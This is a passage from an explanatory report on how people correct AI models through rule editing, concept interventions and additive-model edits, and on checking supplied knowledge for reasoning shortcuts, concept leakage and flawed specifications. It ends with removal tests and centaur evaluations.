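The evidence also depends on who does step 2. In much of the research, a program does it by looking up the right value and entering it. Unlike a person, the program never misses an error or changes a correct value, so these studies measure how much the model would gain from perfect corrections.

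### Choosing among learned rules

*HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool from IBM and the University of Michigan for editing rules learned by a neural method. The example task was to find sentences in legal contracts that imply communication between the parties, such as those about sending notices. The method had learned 188 rules from 28,174 sentences in 149 of IBM's procurement contracts. A rule might require the sentence's verb to be on a list that includes "notify" and "transmit". Each rule has a weight, and the higher the total weight of the rules a sentence satisfies, the more likely it is to be labeled as communication.

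People struggle to follow 188 weighted rules at once, so the tool helps them pick a short, unweighted list in which one matching rule is enough to label a sentence. For each rule, it shows the accuracy on the training sentences, along with up to four sentences the rule labels correctly and up to four it labels wrongly. The user can check what a rule would add to those already chosen, or drop one of its conditions and see which extra sentences the looser rule matches.

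Four IBM data scientists who knew legal contracts each spent about 30 minutes and kept between five and eight rules. The researchers then tested these rules on 1,259 sentences from 11 contracts of other companies.

| Model | F1 on the other companies' contracts |
|---|---|
| All 188 weighted rules, untouched | 0.67 |
| Rules of all four people combined | 0.55 |
| Rules of three people, average | 0.52 |
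| Rules of two people, average | 0.46 |
| Neural network without rules | 0.44 |
| Best rules picked automatically | 0.41 |
| Rules of one person, average | 0.32 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the four people together beat the neural network, 0.55 to 0.44. But the rules they started from scored 0.67, so reducing them to a readable list lowered the score by 0.12 when all four people's work was combined and by 0.35 for the average person alone. The best comparison for judging what the people added is the automatic selection, which took the rules that did best on the training data. On average, one person working alone did worse than the automatic selection, and two did slightly better.

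Teamwork may not explain why scores rose with team size. Yang and colleagues mention that one participant "subsumed the others in all combinations". If this means that the participant's rules alone scored 0.55, the other three people averaged about 0.24. That reading fits the published averages and their spread well. If it is right, a company would gain more from finding the right expert than from pooling four sets of rules. The correctors were real, qualified people, but the result comes from only four of them and one kind of sentence.

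### Repairing rules that a language model wrote

Language models have since made the rules easier to write. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) used one to write text patterns that find personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, a step towards anonymising them. The language model drafts rules from labelled examples and proposes patches for the cases where they fail. The program keeps a patch only if it makes the rules more precise or does not lower F1 on held-out examples.

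After that stage only the rules run. They take about 0.6 milliseconds per passage, compared with roughly 1,500 for asking the language model directly. But they miss more than a neural network trained for the job. On the benchmark's official test, 22 rules found 72% of the personal information, and the network found 92%.

Kovács and colleagues then read the rules and criticized three of them in one sentence each. A rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions. A rule for codes missed application numbers that stood alone, and a rule for people's initials matched ordinary abbreviations. The language model revised the rules in one round, which took 92 seconds.

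| Type of information | Comment from a person | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes, such as case numbers | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Scores differ by about 3 points between runs of the same set-up, so only the gain on quantities is clearly real. This variation could explain the drop in demographic details, though the revision may also have changed rules nobody had criticised.

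The quantities rule, for example, had a fault that testing missed. It matched only two passages in the held-out examples, both correctly, so its measured precision was perfect. Anyone who knows what a case number looks like could see the problem by reading the rule.

The researchers made these corrections themselves. They knew the system and chose which faults to work on, so an outside lawyer might have found fewer faults or described them less usefully. RuleChef also includes a language model that criticises rules through the same channel that people use. Kovács and colleagues did not compare its comments with their own, so the experiment does not show whether the three sentences had to come from people.

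### Editing the explanation of a network

Most neural networks contain no rules to delete. CoExplain, which Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, developed at the National University of Singapore, displays a network's behaviour as a decision tree and turns the edited tree back into a network. It is for data in columns, such as age and blood pressure, and works as follows:

1. To display the logic, the program trains a decision tree to imitate the network's answers. In the user study the two agreed on about 97% of cases.
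2. To accept an edit, it builds a network with the same structure as the edited tree. Each question, such as "is the patient over 60?", becomes a pair of units, one for yes and one for no. Two questions in a row become a unit with the value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so the unit reaches 1 only when both conditions hold. This is the arithmetic of Łukasiewicz logic, which logical neural networks also use.
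3. To improve the edited version, it trains that network on data. The user decides whether training may adjust only the numbers, for example from 60 to 57, or rearrange the questions as well. Two sliders set how closely the result must stick to the user's predictions and to the structure of the user's tree.

The third step came out of a preliminary study in which 14 university participants wrote rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. They could see how accurate their rules were, and the researchers gave them a more accurate ready-made rule for each task. Most still preferred to write rules that followed their own reasoning. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. Participants had trouble choosing exact numbers, such as the blood pressure at which risk begins, and often asked for help.

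This suggests a division of labour in which people decide which factors matter and training determines the numbers. But a rule that makes sense to its author can be wrong, and the participants were content to give up accuracy for rules that made sense to them.

Chen and colleagues gave the 43 participants in the main study knowledge that the network lacked. They split each dataset into two groups of cases with different patterns, trained the network on one group, and gave participants a rule taken from the other. Fifteen participants could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's help. The 14 who edited by hand appear to be the people from the preliminary study, whose results Chen and colleagues carried over into this comparison.

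| Average over the three tasks | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cases like those the network learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on cases like those behind the participants' rule | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits needed to turn the model's tree into the participants' rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

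With CoExplain, accuracy rose by 26 points on the cases that the participants' rule described and fell by 9 points on those the network had already learned. Editing by hand raised accuracy by 22 points on the first group and lowered it by 19 on the second. Whether either edit is worthwhile depends on which cases the system will be used on. For example, an edit would help a hospital whose patients have changed since the training data were collected but hurt one whose patients have not.

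The people who corrected the model were real, but the researchers partly simulated their knowledge by giving them a rule, then tested the model on cases where that rule was right. Experts who rely on their own knowledge can't be sure it is right for the cases the model will face, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of a study with domain experts as a limitation.

Participants who could edit also predicted the AI's answers better. On heart disease, they were right 93% to 94% of the time when they could see the tree, compared with 74% for those who could only read it. Some of that gain arises because it is easier to predict a model that follows a rule you just wrote. CoExplain users accepted about 90% of the changes proposed through training. The suggestions may have been good, but people also tend to approve machine output when agreeing is easy.

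Editing was quicker than labelling in one comparison. On heart disease, a network needed 148 newly labelled cases to match what CoExplain users achieved, which would take about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds a case. The labels came from the participants' rule and so contained no human mistakes, which means that labelling by people would probably have needed more cases.

### Correcting a concept

An X-ray doesn't come with named features, such as "bone spur", that a decision tree could use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which one part predicts concepts that people have named, and another part predicts the answer using only those concepts. For knee X-rays, the model predicted ten concepts that radiologists grade, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

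People name the concepts and label them in the training images. Restricting the model to these concepts had little effect on accuracy. Its typical error on the knees was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best version of the restricted model misidentified 19.9% of birds and the ordinary network 17.5%.

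People can correct a prediction while the model is in use, without retraining it. As an invented example, suppose the second part of the model predicts severity by adding half the grade for narrowing to half the grade for spurs. If the model grades an X-ray 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, it predicts a severity of 2. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set spurs to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.5. The correction doesn't change the model, so it will misread the next X-ray with the same flaw.

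Koh and colleagues tested such corrections with a program that looked up the recorded value of each concept. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on the knee X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They called the bird results optimistic because the program never misidentifies a concept, and wrote that proving a benefit for a radiologist would need studies with people.

Correcting a model's concept values can increase its error even when the corrections are perfect. When Koh and colleagues trained a model with very little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting several concepts sometimes raised the error because the concept values also carried other information that the second part of the model had learned to use.

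Researchers still describe simulated corrections as human ones. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that turns an image into a written caption and classifies the caption. For the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, its test of "human intervention" added the top concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points. Choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class, so the correction gives the model part of the answer, and a person who could reliably make it would have little need for the model.

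### What happened when real people corrected concepts

People are often unsure whether a concept is present. The experiments in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) used concept labels from annotators who also stated how confident they were, and concept bottleneck models handled that uncertainty poorly.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave correctable models to 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise. Each clinician diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or a harmless growth, with a model that was right on seven of them. Seven clinicians changed concept values, making 93 changes in all, but only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. The changes usually made the concept values more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Clinicians who made changes were right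 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

Furby and colleagues attribute this to the model and the clinicians weighing concepts differently. Clinicians correct the concepts that would matter to them, which the model may hardly use. Almost half of the changes also looked like experiments, in which a clinician changed a value to see how the model would react.

Their other study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model's advice. With a less accurate model, people who corrected concepts did better than people who had the option but didn't use it, 84.3% against 75.7% in one pair of groups. Overall the difference was not statistically significant. Correcting concepts may help, but the study can't establish that because the groups were small and participants chose whether to make corrections.

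A much larger experiment tests seeing the concepts separately from correcting them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people recruited online to one of four kinds of support. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, using six concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using six visible features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right.

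| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts people could correct | 83% | 83% |

People who could correct the concepts did no better on emails, and one point better on sparrows, than people who could only see them. Seeing the concepts helped in some cases. On emails the model got wrong, people who could see the concepts but not correct them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

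The participants corrected the model less reliably than a simulated corrector, which changes every concept the model has wrong and none that it has right. They changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On emails, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether a message conveys time pressure, they changed 22% and 9%.

These rates determine whether people's changes improve the concepts overall, and the calculation is like the one for a doctor who overrules a model. Each concept is either present or absent, so changing a right one makes it wrong. If the model has a share w of its concepts wrong, people fix 0.33w of them on sparrows and make 0.05 × (1 − w) wrong. They fix more than they make wrong only if w is above about 13%. On emails, w would have to be above 29%. A perfect corrector would help at any error rate. Some of the participants' changes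 were probably experiments rather than corrections, so the break-even points may be lower.

About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Excluding them, that group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. People who correct concepts may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding people who never corrected concepts made no difference on emails, so care alone is unlikely to explain the gain. They conclude that correctable concepts help when people are unsure of the answer, can easily see whether a concept is present, and use the controls.

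None of the participants were experts, and nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to correct the model. Trained users who get feedback might do better. For now, a builder who sees a gain from simulated corrections should run a trial with the intended users, including a group that sees the concepts but cannot change them.

### Removing a term from an additive model

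When the data are already in columns, a builder can use a model that people can read without a separate explanation. A generalised additive model gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The model then converts the score into a probability. A doctor can see from the curve for age how much each year adds to the risk. Because the model adds the parts together, changing one curve doesn't change the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes such models as about as accurate as complex ones that people can't interpret.

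The best-known case for editing them is a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, trained on 14,199 patients. It learned that having asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the records was real. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the project, explained that patients with asthma tend to go to hospital sooner, doctors regard them as high-risk and often send them to intensive care, and the treatment keeps more of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would send home some of the patients who most need care.

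Researchers had first noticed the pattern in the 1990s, when a program that learned readable rules produced one about asthma. Caruana reasoned that a neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same pattern, and that nobody knew what else it had learned. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the later additive model also assigned lower risk to patients with chest pain or heart disease. The rule-learning program had produced no rules about either condition, so it had revealed only part of the problem.

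An expert can correct the model by changing a single term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma contributes −0.5 to a patient's total and the other terms add up to −2.2. The total of −2.7 corresponds to a risk of death of about 6%. Setting the asthma term to 0 brings the total to −2.2, a risk of 10%, and makes the same correction for every other patient with asthma. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be riskier, because inputs correlated with asthma could pick up the same pattern.

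Zero is a cautious choice made without measurements. Patients with asthma who get no special treatment probably have an above-average risk, but no records show how high it is, and Caruana notes that collecting such records would be unethical.

Step 4 of the loop fails here for the same reason. A model that treats asthma as protective scores better on past records, so an edit that makes the model safer can lower its measured accuracy. A program that keeps only the changes that do well on held-out data, as RuleChef's does, could reject this edit. The expert contributes knowledge of how the data came about, which testing on that data cannot confirm.

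Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people drag, flatten or delete the curves, and used it on the same pneumonia model. A researcher made the edits after discussing each one with a physician on the team. Besides the curve for asthma, they changed the one for age, where the predicted risk dropped sharply after 100. They had no good evidence that centenarians are safer, so they kept the risk at the level of slightly younger patients. The tool showed that overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, that two of the 28 affected patients now got a false alarm, and that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

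A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model gave a higher risk at a body temperature of 96°F than at 95°F, which makes no physiological sense, and its risk dipped at some high fevers. The physician smoothed out both. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings, many of which were probably measurement errors, reasoning that a false alarm is better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues expected a large hospital to adapt the edited model, but their paper contains no results on patients.

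In these examples, clinicians on the research team made the corrections. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, clinicians also inspected a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days. They easily understood the model's curves, and the team removed 18 for being unreadable, reflecting quirks in the data or contradicting medical knowledge. The researchers still described the results of involving clinicians as mixed.

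People also disagree about what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another left the scores unchanged, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

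One participant worried that such a tool would let anyone add any relationship they liked. GAM Changer records the time and reason for each edit, lets users undo edits, and requires them to confirm every edit before saving the model. An auditor can then see what somebody changed and why, and raise any question with someone who has the authority to settle it.

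## Checking the supplied knowledge for errors

A log of edits records who changed a rule and why, but somebody still has to check whether the change was right. Reading the rules catches a slip such as 300 typed for 30, but not a network that attaches the wrong meaning to a rule's words or a specification that a useless program would satisfy.

### Right rules with the wrong meaning

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system gives the right answers while its concepts have the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a self-driving car that follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A neural network decides from each camera image which of these are present, and a program applies the rule. Because labelling everything in every image is expensive, the developers train the system on images marked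 only "stop" or "go".

Suppose the network has learned to label pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The developers later put it in an ambulance and add a rule that it should stop only for pedestrians in an emergency.

| In the image | Network's concepts | Action under the original rule | Action under the ambulance rule | Correct action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
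| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car always acts correctly under the original rule, but under the ambulance rule it drives at the pedestrian and waits when the crossing is empty.

The confusion matters even if the rule never changes. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also depend on whatever the network labels "pedestrian", so the proof could succeed even if the network cannot recognise pedestrians.

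More images of the same kind don't help, because every image falls into one of the table's four rows and the confused network already gets the right action in all four. New data helps only if it contains combinations that the old data lacked. Suppose a network learns to read digits from two sums: a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. If it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it still gets both sums right. Adding a pair of 5s labelled 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding a 5 and a 3 labelled 8 then forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly.

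### Counting the shortcuts

A builder can count the shortcuts in a small task before training anything, by working out which situations the network could mistake for one another without changing the answer. Under the driving rule, only "neither" means go, so the network has to identify it correctly. The other three situations all mean stop, and the network can read each of them as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

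In general, M situations with the same answer multiply the number of readings by Mᴹ. If the rule also names stop signs, seven situations mean stop, and the number rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

Limiting what the network can compute reduces the number of shortcuts, which are wrong readings of the input that still give the right label. If the label indicates only whether two binary digits differ, 16 ways of reading the digits fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each digit separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 throughout.

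Even specialists make mistakes when they check by eye whether the supplied knowledge allows only the intended reading. Marconato and colleagues suggest training the digit network on products as well as sums, so that the pair 4 and 5 has the labels 9 and 20, and the pair 3 and 2 has the labels 5 and 6. They state that only the intended reading then fits. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets all four labels right, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the numbers.

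A solver can do the search more reliably. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give the rules to a solver, which searches for any reading other than the intended one that satisfies them all. In their smallest example, four images show the digits 0 to 3, once each. The first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight readings satisfy these rules. Adding the fact that the second image is a 1 leaves two, and also adding that the first is a 0 leaves only the correct one.

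The search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. Even assuming that every concept belongs to exactly one output, only two of the tasks had no shortcuts. The two driving tasks each had at least 10,000, the number at which the search stopped counting. On one of them, a repair program that fixes the meaning of one output at a time ended up fixing all 21, and on the other it failed.

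Takemura and colleagues represented the driving tasks with only a few invented samples, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts. A count of zero is more reliable, because adding data or rules never creates a new shortcut.

### What removes shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, identified four conditions behind shortcuts: the rules, the training data, the training objective, and what the network can compute, so a remedy has to change at least one of them.

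An expert can sometimes correct the rules by adding one obvious fact, such as that a light is never red and green at once. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights then breaks the rules whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. This works only if the training images include such scenes. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists no test of this remedy on the standard benchmarks. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) add experts' rules about the concepts during training and find that these rules help only if they resolve an ambiguity that the labels leave.

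The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) did this with very few labels on artificial tasks. Its network turns each image into a point. A labelled example marks the place of each concept, and a new image gets the concept with the nearest marker. Training on the rules then can't easily move pedestrians to the place marked "red light". The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, from 0 to 1, using one common neurosymbolic method.

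| Task | Labelled images | F1 without the markers | F1 with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of handwritten digits | One per digit | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | One per shape and colour | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Real driving images | 126 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The gain on the driving images is uncertain, because the variation in scores between runs was about as large as the scores themselves. Every concept also needs a labelled example. On the coloured shapes, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

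Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried three other remedies with the same method on the digit task. The first rewarded the network for keeping enough information to redraw the image, the second rewarded it for using all the concepts, and the third labelled every 4 and 9 in the training set. None scored above 0.07 alone, but all three together scored 0.98. A builder who tests remedies one at a time could wrongly conclude that none works.

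Shortcuts remain an unsolved problem on real driving images. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried, including concept labels, and none removed every shortcut.

If labels are scarce, the builder can choose which concepts people should label by training several networks to high accuracy on the same task and comparing them. If one network labels the figure on a crossing "pedestrian" and another labels it "red light", the rules aren't enough to determine that concept, so a person should label it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rules do determine a concept, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. A method called BEARS makes this less likely by training the networks to differ. Having people label the concepts on which these networks disagree most reduces shortcuts with fewer labels than labeling those about which a single network is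 most uncertain.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs in models that reach their answers through named concepts, when the concept scores carry information that the names don't cover. This often makes the model more accurate, because a list of concepts rarely captures everything that matters, but it can make a person's correction useless or harmful.

The invented knee model adds half the grade for narrowing to half the grade for bone spurs. Suppose images from an old scanner make spurs look one grade worse than they are, and the model learns during training to recognise those images and subtract half a grade from its answer. A patient with narrowing of 1 and spurs of 2 gets a spur score of 3, and the model correctly answers 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. If a radiologist then corrects the spur score to 2, the model still subtracts half a grade and wrongly answers 1.

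Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this happens on photographs of 200 bird species. Their models had 50 named concepts and an extra channel for other information. A program corrected the concepts to their true values one at a time, in 512 random orders.

With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts made the predictions worse on average. An existing remedy, which trains the model to answer well once every concept is correct, fixed this. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the predictions were still worse at some point than with no corrections. Users will probably correct only a few of the 50 concepts, so they will mostly see these partly corrected predictions. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse. The penalty cut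 the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average worst harm by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91.2% and 51.4% figures include any increase in prediction error, however small.

Harm was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species. A builder can therefore reduce the harm by asking experts which concepts are missing.

Some researchers think leakage can be harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a model can stay both accurate and correctable if corrections don't overwrite the leaked information and the information about each concept stays in that concept's part of the model. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that two formal conditions from this work are not enough to make leakage harmless. A model can meet one exactly and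 the other as closely as anyone likes, but a correct intervention can still do unlimited harm.

Builders can test for leakage in two ways. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above what the best possible predictor could reach from the true concepts. If that predictor could identify 80% of birds and the model identifies 86%, at least 6 points of the model's accuracy come from other information. This comparison doesn't work for models with a deliberate extra channel, which can legitimately exceed the limit. Builders can also correct the concepts on labelled cases, in the order users would, and count the answers that get worse. This second test works with or without an extra channel.

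### Specifications that nobody meant

A specification can be exact and still differ from what its author had in mind. One example specification for the antibiotic system was "For every possible patient, lower clearance never leads to a higher dose". A program that gives every patient nothing satisfies it, and so does one that gives every patient 2,000 mg. A proof assistant would accept a proof that either program meets the specification.

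The specification is also too strict. After the pharmacist adds the exception for dialysis, a dialysis patient with almost no clearance may rightly get more of the drug than another patient with a clearance of 20. A checker that enforces the specification would reject the better rules.

A builder can test whether a specification is too weak by writing obviously wrong programs and checking whether the specification rejects them. Software testers call a similar technique mutation testing. A specification for antibiotic dosing, for example, should reject a program that gives no drug and one that ignores the patient's kidneys. Each wrong program that passes points to a missing statement, such as a minimum dose for patients with healthy kidneys. The builder can also test whether the specification is too strict by checking whether it accepts doses that pharmacists have already approved.

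Translating ordinary language into logic adds errors, and a computer can't detect most of them. GPT-4's drafts of the planning models had roughly one error for every seven parameters and conditions, and nearly all the errors were well-formed but false statements.

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a long policy has many rules to get wrong. If a model translates each rule correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets every rule in a 100-rule policy right only 37% of the time. Accuracy per rule is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy is safe to enforce.

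Random test cases find the remaining errors slowly. If a rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of 100, it has about a 60% chance of passing 50 random tests, and the builder needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of finding the error. Cases at the edge of a rule find errors much faster. For "halve the dose below 30 ml per minute", testing clearances of 29, 30 and 31 would show whether somebody typed 300, or wrote "at most 30" instead of "below 30".

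### Rules that age or conflict

A rule can become wrong when the policy behind it changes. If the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days, the old rule will still approve refunds on day 20. A stored test case labelled "day 20, refund due" will also be out of date, so the correct rule will fail it and the old rule will pass. Each test case therefore needs a date and the version of the policy it came from, just as each rule needs an author and a source.

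Everyday use often shows signs that a rule is out of date. Staff may override it more and more often, or it may stop applying to any case. Neither sign proves that the rule is wrong, but both are easy to count. A yearly review can come too late for knowledge that changes as fast as XCON's did.

Two rules can contradict each other for years before a case exposes the conflict. Suppose one pharmacist halves the dose when clearance is below 30, and another writes that patients over 100 kg never get less than 1,000 mg. Both rules sound sensible, but a patient who weighs 110 kg and has a clearance of 25 starts at 1,650 mg, which the first rule cuts to 825 mg, below the second rule's minimum. A solver can find such patients by searching for a weight and a clearance for which no dose satisfies every rule. The pharmacists can then discuss a specific patient instead of two abstract rules.

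The damage a wrong rule does depends on how strictly the system enforces it. Song and Hoehndorf compare hard rules, which make some combinations of concepts impossible, with soft rules, which only make them less likely. Suppose a network learns about traffic lights from images labelled "stop" or "go", and is given the false rule that every image contains a red or a green light. If the rule is hard, the network can't correctly describe an image of a country road with no lights. It can answer "go" only by reporting a green light that isn't there, so the wrong rule creates a reasoning shortcut.

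A wrong soft rule pushes the network in the same direction as a wrong hard one, but Song and Hoehndorf prove that the effect of wrong soft rules has a limit. A single wrong hard rule can remove every combination that explains a label, so the network learns nothing from examples with that label. Song and Hoehndorf therefore use hard rules only for facts that the task guarantees, and soft ones for experts' rules. This advice applies to training, not to checks on final answers, such as a maximum dose.

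### A checking procedure

No published study has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines the tests above with some that earlier builders used.

1. **Have someone else write the test cases.** A person who hasn't seen the rules collects cases with known answers, because an author who misunderstands the policy will put the same mistake into the rules and the tests. The set should include the edges of each rule and cases that separate similar concepts, such as a pedestrian at a green light.

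2. **Check the concepts as well as the answers.** If a network supplies concepts to the rules, people label those concepts on the test cases and compare. The builder then corrects the wrong ones and counts how many answers get worse. It also helps to run a trial rule that treats two similar concepts differently, as the ambulance rule does.

3. **Read the consequences back in plain language.** An expert may approve "halve the dose below 30 ml per minute" at a glance. The same expert may object to the sentence "An 80 kg patient gets 1,200 mg at a clearance of 30 and 600 mg at 29", because the dose doubles over a difference that is smaller than the error in most measurements of clearance. A program, not a language model, should work out these examples from the formal rules.

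4. **Drop the rules one at a time and rerun the tests.** If the answers get worse without a rule, the rule is useful. If they improve, either the rule or the test cases may be wrong. If nothing changes, another rule may cover the same cases, or no test case may reach this one, so the builder should add a case that only this rule decides. Two rules that duplicate each other will both look useless when dropped separately, so it is worth dropping suspected duplicates together. With 20 rules, this takes 21 runs. These are cheap if a program applies the rules to finished answers, but each one means retraining if the rules shaped a network.

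The score isn't always right, as the asthma term in the pneumonia model showed, so an expert has to be able to keep a change that lowers the score and record the reason.

5. **Bring in a second expert.** The second expert decides the test cases without seeing the rules, the system's answers or the first expert's. Suppose the two experts agree on 90% of cases and the system agrees with the first on 99%. The rules may then have captured that person's habits along with the medicine. The cases on which the experts differ show where the rules need another condition, a clearer definition or a decision by whoever is responsible for them. A colleague from the same ward has probably picked up the same habits, so the second expert should come from another hospital.

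## Testing whether people are still essential

A rule can pass every check for errors and still be unnecessary, because a newer model may reach the same answers without it. A removal test takes the people, or the knowledge they supplied, out of the system and measures what gets worse. People's own impressions are a poor substitute for this test. Leslie (2026), in *Why I Don't Believe In Centaurs*, argues that writers who draft heavily with AI are deceiving themselves if they feel they did the thinking. That is one critic's opinion about essays, but pharmacists who like their dosing system also don't know how well it would work without them.

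### Five versions of the same system

A full test runs the same cases through five versions of the system. This table gives hypothetical results for the antibiotic system on 1,000 patients for whom a separate panel has determined the correct doses.

| Version | What happens | Correct doses |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Pharmacists choose each dose without the system | 840 |
| AI alone | The best available model goes straight from the patient's record to a dose | 880 |
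| AI with knowledge it wrote itself | The same model first writes its own dosing rules, then follows them | 900 |
| AI with frozen human knowledge | The system applies the pharmacists' rules as they stood on a fixed date, with no pharmacist present | 940 |
| Human and AI together | The system applies the rules, and pharmacists check doses and change rules as they go | 950 |

Each comparison isolates something different.

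| Comparison | Gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against human alone | 110 | Augmentation |
| Together, against the better of human alone and AI alone | 70 | Synergy |
| Frozen human knowledge, against AI alone | 60 | What the written rules are worth |
| Frozen human knowledge, against the AI's own knowledge | 40 | How much of that the model could not have written |
| Together, against frozen human knowledge | 10 | What pharmacists add by being there |

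The pharmacists in this hospital matter mainly because of what they wrote down. If the hospital only compared pharmacists working with and without the system, it would see 110 more correct doses with the system but could not tell whether it still needed the pharmacists.

The gain of 10 patients may be luck. Suppose the last two versions differ on 30 patients, and the one with pharmacists present is right on 20 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

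The comparisons are fair only if every version in them is set up well. The network in the dosing system predicts only kidney clearance, so the "AI alone" version has to be a separate model set up properly for the whole task. The model that writes its own rules needs the manuals and past cases that the pharmacists had, and a chance to revise its rules after seeing them fail. Otherwise the gap of 40 may exist only because the pharmacists had better documents. The frozen rules need testing on cases from after the freezing date, and again some months later to measure how quickly they become outdated.

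### Centaur evaluations

Most benchmarks test AI alone. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) proposed centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI solve a task together and are scored as a pair. They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so testing models without people pushes the field towards replacing people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar case from labour economics, treating benchmark design as a way to steer research towards tools that raise people's productivity.

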